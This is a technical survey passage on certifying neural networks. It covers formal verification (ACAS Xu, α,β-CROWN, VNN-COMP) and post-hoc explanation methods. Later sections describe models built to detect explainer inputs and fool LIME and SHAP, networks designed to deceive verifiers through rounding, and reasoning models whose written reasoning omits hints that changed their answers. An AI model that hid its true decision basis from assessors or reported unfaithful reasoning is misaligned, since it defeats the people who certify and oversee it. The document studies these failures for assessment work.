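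Rounding can also undermine a mathematical proof about a network. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behaved well in exact arithmetic but misbehaved when a computer used a certain precision or order of addition. Every verification program they tested failed to detect this. A proof therefore has to cover the arithmetic of the device that will run the network. The result does not show how often an honest developer would meet the problem, because these networks were designed to deceive.

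Cima and colleagues recommend quantising and pruning the network during training, so that it can adapt, and then repeating any test on the final hardware if its result might not carry over. Repeating tests is slow but often feasible. To show an error rate below one in a million, the network must process three million images without error, which would take about six days at six images a second. The developer has to consider repeating the work whenever the chip or the conversion software changes.

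### Small networks that save computation

Some developers adopt a neural network because it needs less memory than what it replaces. Aircraft collision-avoidance systems can look up their advice in very large tables, and researchers have compressed the tables of ACAS Xu, a system for drones, into small networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) combines such networks with a much smaller table for the cases that the networks do not cover. In a system for horizontal manoeuvres, the networks covered 99.65% of cases on average. That system and one for vertical manoeuvres would both fit in the memory of current avionics.

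The collision-avoidance networks are also fast, averaging 33 microseconds per answer in the horizontal system and 57 in the vertical one. Systems of this family update their advice about once a second. The averages were measured on a workstation GPU and are not worst-case times on certified hardware, but they leave room for a processor thousands of times slower. The design accepts only a fixed list of inputs, so developers can check the answer to every one. They could not do this for a camera, because even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible versions.

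## Proving properties of a neural network

Developers can test a collision-avoidance network on every input if it accepts only a fixed list of them, but most networks accept far more inputs than anyone could test. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. It can cover infinitely many inputs because it works with ranges of numbers instead of single cases.

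### Stating a property

A property consists of a set X of inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. A network f satisfies the property if

f(x) is in S for every x in X.

For the altimeter network, X could contain every pair of readings up to 50,000 feet that differ by no more than 200 feet, and S could contain every value of y that gives no warning. The version with the faulty weight passed three tests, but a verification program would find a counterexample, such as both altimeters reading 30,000 feet.

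For images, researchers usually prove robustness, which means that small changes to one picture do not alter its label. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, define it for a picture x with the correct label c. The network is robust at x within a distance ε if

f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i.

Here f_c is the network's score for label c and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. All the pixels may change at once, each by up to ε.

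A verifier can prove a property, find a counterexample or give up. It is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it never gives up given enough time. Soundness matters more for certification, because an unsound verifier could approve a dangerous network.

### Bounding a small network by hand

Part of an example network from Kwiatkowska and Zhang is enough to show how verifiers work. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which both lie between −1 and 1:

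h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + 3h₂

Suppose that y is a steering angle in degrees and must never exceed 6.5. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries the range of possible values through the network one layer at a time:

1. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 2.
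3. The output y therefore lies between 0 and 2 + 3 × 2 = 8.

These bounds are sound, since y can never leave this range, but they are loose. The method does not account for the fact that h₁ and h₂ cannot both be 2, since h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. Because 8 is greater than 6.5, the method cannot prove the property, but it has not found a violation either.

Splitting each ReLU into two cases, on and off, gives an exact answer, because the network is linear in each combination.

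| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for y | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 6 |
| On | Off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | 3x₁ − 3x₂ | 6 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The maximum value of y is therefore 6, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, so the property holds. The drawback is that a network with 300 units can have as many as 2³⁰⁰ cases to check, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

A compromise is to replace each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For a sum s between −2 and 2, max(0, s) is at most 1 + s/2. Substituting this for both units gives

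y ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 3 + 3(x₁ − x₂)/2 = 4 + 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 7.

This bound is tighter than 8 because the formula keeps track of how both units depend on x₂. It is still above 6.5, but now splitting h₁ alone completes the proof:

- If h₁ is on, y ≤ 3 + 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 6.
- If h₁ is off, y ≤ 3 + 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ ≤ 6.

That takes two cases instead of four. Splitting h₂ first would have left one case with a bound of 7, and that case would have needed another split, so a verifier's speed depends on which units it splits first. Researchers call this method of splitting and bounding "branch and bound".

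### Why some proofs take so long

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their version of the problem is to determine whether any input within given linear limits produces an output within another set of linear limits. To verify safety, an engineer sets the output limits to describe the unsafe outputs and tries to show that no input within the input limits produces one.

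The problem belongs to the class NP because running the network is a quick way to check a proposed input. It is NP-complete because every other problem in NP can be translated into it. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof translates a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a condition with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

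1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n conditions, so its output can reach n only if a single choice satisfies every condition. A fast method for verifying any network would therefore also solve any 3-SAT problem quickly.

This result concerns the worst case, and real networks can be easier to verify, but Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) also found that computing time grew steeply in practice in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*. Their networks used 84 inputs to suggest how a car on a motorway should move, and should never suggest a fast move to the left when another car was there. Calculating the highest leftward speed a network could suggest took 5.4 seconds with four layers of 10 units and 3.7 hours with four layers of 50. With layers of 60 units, the calculation did not finish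 within the time limit, although proving that the speed never exceeded 3 metres per second took only about three hours. The maximum varied from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second even though the networks had learned from the same data, so a proof for one network does not apply to another from the same training process.

### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

ACAS Xu advises a drone whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers originally stored the advice in a lookup table with seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The table took up more than 2 GB, which raised concern about whether it would fit in certified avionics.

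Researchers first replaced the table with one neural network, then with 45 smaller ones that ran faster and together needed less than 3 MB. Each of the 45 handles one combination of previous advice and time to loss of separation. It takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six hidden layers with 300 ReLU units in total. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

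Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network accepts any value between the tested ones, so simulation could not rule out bad advice. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties and used their verifier, Reluplex, to search for violations.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts | 110 hours |
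| 2. In a similar situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proof, 35 violations | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4. If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 for each | 84 proofs | 11 hours |
| 5. If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proof | 5 hours |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | None completed |
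| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violation | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in three other regions | 1 for each | 3 proofs | 83 hours |

Reluplex avoids most of the splitting by treating the input and output of each ReLU as two separate variables. It lets their values violate the ReLU function temporarily, repairs the violations one at a time, and splits a unit only after five attempts to repair it. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to determine the state of all the others. On eight simpler problems, Reluplex found every solution within 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers solved only three within four hours.

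The violations of the two properties had different causes. Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, so the property was stricter than the system needed. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining. Engineers therefore still have to decide whether a violation found by a verifier is a fault in the network or in the property.

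The proofs also cover only the networks' advice in particular situations. They do not show that the drone will avoid the other aircraft if it follows that advice, because that also depends on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues left that question to later work.

### Current verifiers

Verifiers have since become much faster. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) uses an extended set of 186 ACAS Xu checks, each with a limit of 116 seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools completed all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The checks included property 7, which Reluplex could not settle. All three tools ran on graphics processors, which explains part of the gain.

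The winner, α,β-CROWN, is a branch-and-bound tool that uses straight lines to bound each ReLU, as in the steering example:

1. It calculates a range for the sum entering each unit. If the range is entirely positive or negative, the unit is always on or always off and needs no approximation.
2. For every other unit, it places one line above the ReLU and one below. The lower line can have any slope α between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as possible.
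3. If the bound does not settle the question, it splits a unit or an input range into two cases. A second set of adjustable numbers, β, adds the condition for each case, such as x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, to the bound.
4. It repeats the process for many cases in parallel, discarding each one that it proves safe.

Later additions reduce the number of cases. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, cuts away parts of a region that the linear bounds have already ruled out. It more than halved the running time of checks on whether a neural controller keeps a system stable, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

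In the main part of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The table shows its results on five sets of problems.

| Task | Weights per network | Inputs | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Estimating the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
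| Generating road images from a stated distance | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Classifying small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Classifying small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |

The number of weights alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. A network with tens of millions of weights may be manageable if it has only five inputs, while every tool can fail on an image classifier with under four million. The photograph sets are also harder than a random sample, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both sets, left out pictures that a basic method could verify.

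The problems about aircraft parts, from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, show that engineers can write properties directly from their knowledge of how parts wear. Some properties require monotonicity, meaning that a steady change in a sensor reading must move a part's estimated life in the expected direction. Others require the estimate to stay in a given range under stated conditions.

Developers can train an image classifier to be easier to verify, but its accuracy may be low. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. One network, trained for changes of up to 2 levels out of 255 in each colour value, classified 84% of the photographs correctly and was provably robust to such changes on 66%. Another, trained for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57% correctly and was provably robust on 35%. In 5% of 60,000 checks on six such networks,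 the verification program α,β-CROWN did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

Verifiers can themselves contain mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Vibecheck, which two researchers had created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second and gave none. The organisers eventually want every verifier to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Assessors would then no longer have to trust the verifier itself.

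### Explanations that carry a proof

The same tools can explain a decision by finding a set of input features whose values guarantee it, whatever values the other features take. Researchers call this an abductive explanation. Attribution scores, which rate how much each feature contributed to an output, do not provide this guarantee.

Suppose that the steering network triggers an alert when y is above 1. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, y is 6 and the alert sounds. A program can find an explanation by releasing one input at a time:

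1. It lets x₂ vary while x₁ stays at 1. Then y = 4 − 2x₂, which is always at least 2, so the alert always sounds and x₂ is unnecessary.
2. It lets x₁ vary too. If both inputs are −1, y is 0 and the alert stops, so x₁ is necessary.

The explanation is x₁ = 1. It is minimal, because removing anything from it destroys the guarantee.

This method needs one verification for each feature. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels needs 784 verifications, which would take up to 25 hours at 116 seconds each. A medical scan of 224 by 224 pixels would take up to 67 days at the same rate, and each verification would probably be harder. Trying the features in a different order can produce a different minimal set. Finding the smallest possible set is harder, since n features have 2ⁿ possible subsets. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods that search for the best explanation by a chosen measure, such as its length.

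Limiting how far the other features can change makes each proof easier, but it can also make the explanation useless. If the network is robust to changes of that size in all its inputs, no feature needs to stay fixed, and the minimal set is empty. The explanation is informative only if the allowed changes are large enough to alter the decision, and larger changes usually take longer to verify. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues needed six seconds to prove robustness within a distance of 0.01 and four hours within 0.1.

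### What the proofs do not cover

Engineers can define "directly ahead" with distances and angles, but nobody has a formal definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. A robustness proof avoids the need for a definition by starting from a picture that a person has labelled, but it covers only near copies of that picture. One set of problems in VNN-COMP involves slight movements of an indoor camera, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. A network could be provably robust around every picture in its test set and still miss a pedestrian in an unfamiliar pose.

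Another approach is to attach a second network that generates the camera image from a few physical quantities. Kaulen and colleagues describe an example for a taxiing aircraft. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent the surroundings, and produces the image that a controller uses to steer. Engineers can then state properties of the combined network in terms of position and heading. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60 problems of this kind. But the proofs apply only to images the generator can produce, so developers need other evidence that these include the images the real camera will capture.

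A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may also fail on hardware that rounds its results, as Szász and colleagues showed by building deceptive networks. The problem also occurs without deception. In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. Engineers can leave room for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than necessary, if they know how large the rounding errors can be.

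Language models are still far beyond these methods. The transformers that classify images in VNN-COMP have at most 76,000 weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to verify the next word fragment chosen by GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, under small changes to the numbers that represent its input. The method widens its estimated bounds by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, it verified 54% of the samples at one size of change, but some of its guarantees were false. With a factor of 2, it verified 40%, and a search found no false guarantees in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model.

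Those 450 checks are tests, so they do not prove that the method is sound. Even if they were independent, the 3/n rule would show only that fewer than about one check in 150 gives a false guarantee. A language model with eight billion weights is about 65 times the size of GPT-2. An answer of 200 fragments would also need a guarantee for each one.

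## Explaining single decisions after training

A verifier can explain a decision with a guarantee, but doing so for one medical scan could take weeks. Engineers more often use methods that finish in seconds or minutes but offer no guarantee. Researchers call the results post-hoc explanations because a separate program produces them after training. Most are attributions, which give each input feature a score. An attribution is faithful if it matches what the network computed, but even a plausible attribution may be unfaithful.

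AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, distinguish three questions that a request for an explanation can mean: "Why P?", "What if not P?" and "Why P, rather than Q?", where P is the network's answer and Q is an alternative. If the network labels a picture as a spoonbill, a pink wading bird, the body and head may answer the first question. A flamingo has a similar body, so the neck, which lacks the flamingo's S shape, explains why the network answered "spoonbill" rather than "flamingo".

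### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them to divide a model's output among its input features, a method they called SHAP. Let v(S) be the output to expect when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the score of feature i is

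φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The first is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian with a score of 0.90, and an engineer groups the input into three features: the figure's outline, its motion, and the background, which contains a zebra crossing. The table gives invented outputs for all eight combinations of these features.

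| Known features | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Outline | 0.30 |
| Motion | 0.20 |
| Background | 0.50 |
| Outline and motion | 0.40 |
| Outline and background | 0.80 |
| Motion and background | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.90 |

The weight is 1/3 when the background joins an empty set, 1/6 when it joins one other feature and 1/3 when it joins both. Its score is therefore

1/3 × (0.50 − 0.10) + 1/6 × (0.80 − 0.30) + 1/6 × (0.60 − 0.20) + 1/3 × (0.90 − 0.40) = 0.45.

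The same calculation gives 0.25 for the outline and 0.10 for the motion. The three scores add up to 0.80, the difference between the output with all three features and the output with none. The crossing contributed 0.45 to the report of a pedestrian, more than the pedestrian's outline and motion combined.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values combine three properties. The scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or increases it.

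The drawback is computing time, because each extra feature doubles the number of sets. The image detector from the earlier estimate takes at least 1.9 milliseconds per image on a Jetson T3000. Explaining one of its decisions would take about a million runs, or 33 minutes, with 20 features, and 24 days with 30. If every pixel of a 224 by 224 image were a feature, the number of sets would have 15,105 digits. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

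Practical programs approximate the scores by trying a random sample of the sets of inputs. Explaining the same decision twice can therefore give different scores, and halving the random error takes about four times as many runs of the network. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, needs fewer runs because it estimates all the scores together.

The way these programs fill in missing features causes a more serious loss. By definition, the filled-in values should be likely given the known ones. Most programs instead take them at random from other examples, which assumes that the features are independent. To score one altimeter in the earlier network, such a program might combine its reading of 30,000 feet with a reading of 10,000 feet from another flight. The network would output a huge disagreement that no real aircraft produces, and the explanation would include that output. Replacing missing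 features with their averages needs even less computation, but it also requires the model to be linear.

### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a year before SHAP, fits a simple formula to the network's behaviour around one input. For an image it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, and grey out a random selection of patches in each.
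3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Give each copy z a weight π(z), which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. Find the linear formula g, using at most K patches, that minimises the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the network's output.

The coefficients of g are the explanation. A coefficient of 0.3 for a patch means that, according to the formula, showing the patch raises the output by 0.3.

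Like SHAP, LIME needs no access to the weights. In 2016, explaining one decision of Inception, a large image classifier, with LIME took about ten minutes. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME's form of explanation does not suit some behaviour. For example, if a network labels brownish photographs "retro", no single patch is responsible. LIME's linear formula may also fit the network badly even close to the input, although the program can measure and report how badly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the random choice of altered copies of the input as a further source of uncertainty.

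LIME and Kernel SHAP use the same kind of calculation with different weights. LIME's developers chose its weights by rule of thumb. Lundberg and Lee showed that these weights do not produce Shapley values, so LIME's scores may not add up to the model's output.

### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Someone who has the weights can use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. The software that trains networks already computes them. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only input and must be responsible for the output.

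Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. Multiplying the average gradient of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in output. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′). In practice, calculating the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations, however many features there are.

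The result depends on the baseline. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture, so the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero for every black pixel. A pedestrian's black coat would receive zero attribution even if the network relied on it.

Grad-CAM produces heatmaps for convolutional networks, the usual kind of image classifier. The last convolutional layer of such a network contains many small grids, called feature maps, each showing where one learned pattern appears in the picture. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, combine them in two steps. The weight αₖ of map Aₖ is the average gradient of the chosen label's score over all cells of the map. The heatmap is then

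max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

Grad-CAM takes one run of the network and part of a gradient calculation, so it is fast enough to use on thousands of pictures. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues studied, the heatmaps had 14 by 14 cells. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so the heatmap shows roughly where the evidence for a decision lies but not what it is.

### Counterfactuals

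*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) argues for explaining a decision by describing how the input would have to differ to change it. Suppose the correct altimeter network gives a warning at readings of 30,000 and 30,300 feet. A counterfactual explanation is that it would not have given a warning if the second reading had been 30,200.

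Anyone can check this claim by running the network once, but an attribution score can't be checked this way. However, the network would also not have raised an alarm if the first reading had been 30,100, so one decision can have several equally good explanations. In images, the smallest change that alters a decision may be invisible, like the one that made AlexNet label a school bus an ostrich. Such an explanation is accurate but of little use, so developers have to restrict the search to realistic changes.

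### Finding a reliance on the background

The most practical use of these methods is to suggest what to test next. Given the high score for the zebra crossing, an engineer would photograph pedestrians away from crossings, and crossings without pedestrians, then count the detector's errors on both.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a flawed classifier by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to label any animal in snow a wolf. They then showed ten of its decisions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Twelve of the students suggested that the classifier might be relying on the snow or background. After seeing LIME's explanations, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three. This was an easy case because the classifier relied on a single cue that anyone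 could see.

Selvaraju and colleagues found a less obvious fault in a network that distinguished doctors from nurses. Grad-CAM's heatmaps highlighted faces and hair. The training pictures came from an image search in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, so the network had learned to use gender. Adding female doctors and male nurses while keeping the total number of pictures the same raised its accuracy on new pictures from 82% to 90%.

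An explanation can also show that a test is misleading. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' text classifiers separated messages about atheism from those about Christianity with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in message headers and had nothing to do with religion. Its accuracy was 57% on websites about the same two subjects. A version trained without many of these words scored 89% on the original test and 69% on the websites. A developer who looked only at the test scores would therefore have chosen the classifier that did worse on the websites.

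In the last two cases, new data confirmed what the explanation had suggested. Without such a check, an explanation can serve as evidence for certification only if it is faithful to how the network made the decision.

### Randomised weights and labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether explanations depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception network with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output back to the input. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a faithful explanation of its output for a picture of a bird should differ greatly from the explanation for the trained network.

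Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The pictures from both failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained network.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the randomisation began, but the bird remained visible in the picture. The formula multiplies each gradient by the input, so the input's shape appears in the picture regardless of what the network computes. An assessor judging by eye could mistake such a picture for a sensible explanation.

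In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks on the shuffled labels until over 95% were memorised. Such a network's answers have no valid basis, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in pictures of handwritten numbers.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the outcome depends on the task. It used pictures with multiple objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these pictures because it highlighted the right object and its output clearly differed from its output for a random network. This result weakens the case against guided backpropagation, but it also means that a method that passes on one set of pictures may not be faithful on another.

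### Models that hide what drives them

LIME and SHAP run the network on artificial inputs, which makes them easy to deceive. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models with three parts. A detector separates real inputs from those generated by LIME or SHAP. Real inputs go to a biased model that uses only one sensitive feature, such as race, while artificial inputs go to a harmless model that uses an unrelated feature. LIME and SHAP therefore mostly explain the harmless model, which makes none of the real decisions.

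The table shows how often the explanations no longer ranked the sensitive feature first, when the harmless model used one feature.

| Decision | Sensitive feature | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Violent crime (1,994 communities) | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| Credit (1,000 applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% |

Models built to deceive LIME made all the same decisions on real data as the biased models they disguised. Those built to deceive SHAP matched the biased models in only 75% to 91% of cases. Models built to deceive LIME also failed to deceive SHAP, so an assessor gains something by using both methods. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such models.

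An honest applicant would not build such a model, but the weakness behind the attack also affects networks built in good faith. A scan with grey patches is an out-of-distribution input, on which a network may give an output with unjustified confidence. That output influences the scores, even though no patient will ever produce such a scan.

### When methods disagree

Two methods can also explain the same decision differently without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers. Suppose a network outputs the lower of two fuel gauge readings, 1 and 3 tonnes, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the gauge that reads 1, because along the line from the baseline only changes in that gauge affect the output. Shapley values give each gauge half the credit, because neither can raise the output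 while the other is at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

The differences on real pictures are large. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with a direct test, covering patches of 2,510 images and measuring how much the score changed. The rank correlation was only 0.25, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They presented this as a good result because guided backpropagation reached 0.17. An assessor given a heatmap from each method would have no obvious way to choose between them.

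### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions can show if raising a feature will raise the output, and if the output responds to the feature at all. Their theorems cover every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average baseline output. It is linear in their sense if, for a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, it scores each feature by its own function alone.

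Three small networks illustrate the problem. Suppose each takes a car's speed x as its only input and outputs the braking force. The current speed is x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x) | 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 max(0, x) − 6 max(0, x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

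When a network has only one input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0, so all three networks receive the same attribution. But if the car goes slightly faster, the first network brakes harder, the second brakes equally hard and the third brakes less, and an engineer who saw only the attribution could not tell which network was in the car.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same is possible with any number of features. For any local behaviour and any score, some network has both, provided that the family of networks is flexible enough to include simple piecewise linear functions and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. They then treated the engineer's question as a statistical test. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all the networks in question, of detecting a behaviour that is present, and specificity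 is the lowest probability of correctly reporting that it is absent. For any test that uses only the attribution,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

which is what tossing a coin achieves.

This is a worst-case result, and training may not produce such awkward networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on eight datasets, training ten networks on each. They found the true answers by varying one feature at a time around 20 examples per network. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on both questions. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing. The image test scored single pixels, though, while engineers usually look at whole regions.

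Another reply is that SHAP scores are only meant to account for the output's change from the baseline. In the braking example, 1 is exactly how much the output rose from the baseline. The mathematics is sound in that sense, but people often read more into the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials whose researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on survival, although values near zero do not show this.

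*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that the problem is more basic, because scores for single features fail on very simple functions once features are correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features together. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the network on changed inputs. For example, a few runs can show whether more speed leads to more braking, without any theory of attribution.

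### A language model's stated reasoning

A language model can generate an explanation of its answer, and many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to read, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, so it may not include what determined the answer.

Researchers can measure how often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the hint changes the answer to C, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic reported the results of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have replaced both,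 so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the test can be repeated on any model.

Scoring only the text of an explanation is much less informative. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, studied explanations by Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. They scored an explanation as more faithful if it repeated words from the question, contained the model's answer, had overlapping steps and used words such as "because". The average score was 4.32 out of 5. In one of their tests, only 1.1% of the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones, though they also report an accuracy above 70%. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer can get full marks, and the score doesn't measure what the model computed.

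Testers can adapt the planted-cue method to a car that brakes and then displays "pedestrian ahead". They remove the pedestrian from the recorded scene and see whether the car still brakes. If it does, the explanation was false or incomplete.

### Certifying explanations as well as predictions

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, August 2026) argues that an authority should require evidence of how a model decides as well as how accurate it is. The paper's central theorem uses an input that never varies during testing. For example, a flight network might have an extra input that equals 1 when an ice sensor trips and 0 otherwise, and every test might take place in warm weather. Two versions of the network, one giving this input a weight of zero and the other a large weight, would produce identical outputs in these tests. Their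 accuracy, confidence and conformal coverage would therefore match, even though only the second version would go wrong in icy weather.

Shakhovska and colleagues confirmed this on an artificial problem. The two models made the same predictions on all the certification data, but when the dormant input became active, one was 82% accurate and the other 41%. They also proved an approximate version of the result for inputs that vary slightly during testing.

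They propose certifying a "competence envelope", the set of operating conditions in which two requirements hold together. Conformal coverage must be at least 0.88, against a target of 0.90, and the explanation must stay close to a reference. They measure the second by

S = 1 − cos(φ, φ₀),

where φ lists the model's attribution for every feature, φ₀ is the same list under reference conditions, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. S is 0 if the proportions are unchanged, and the limit is 0.20.

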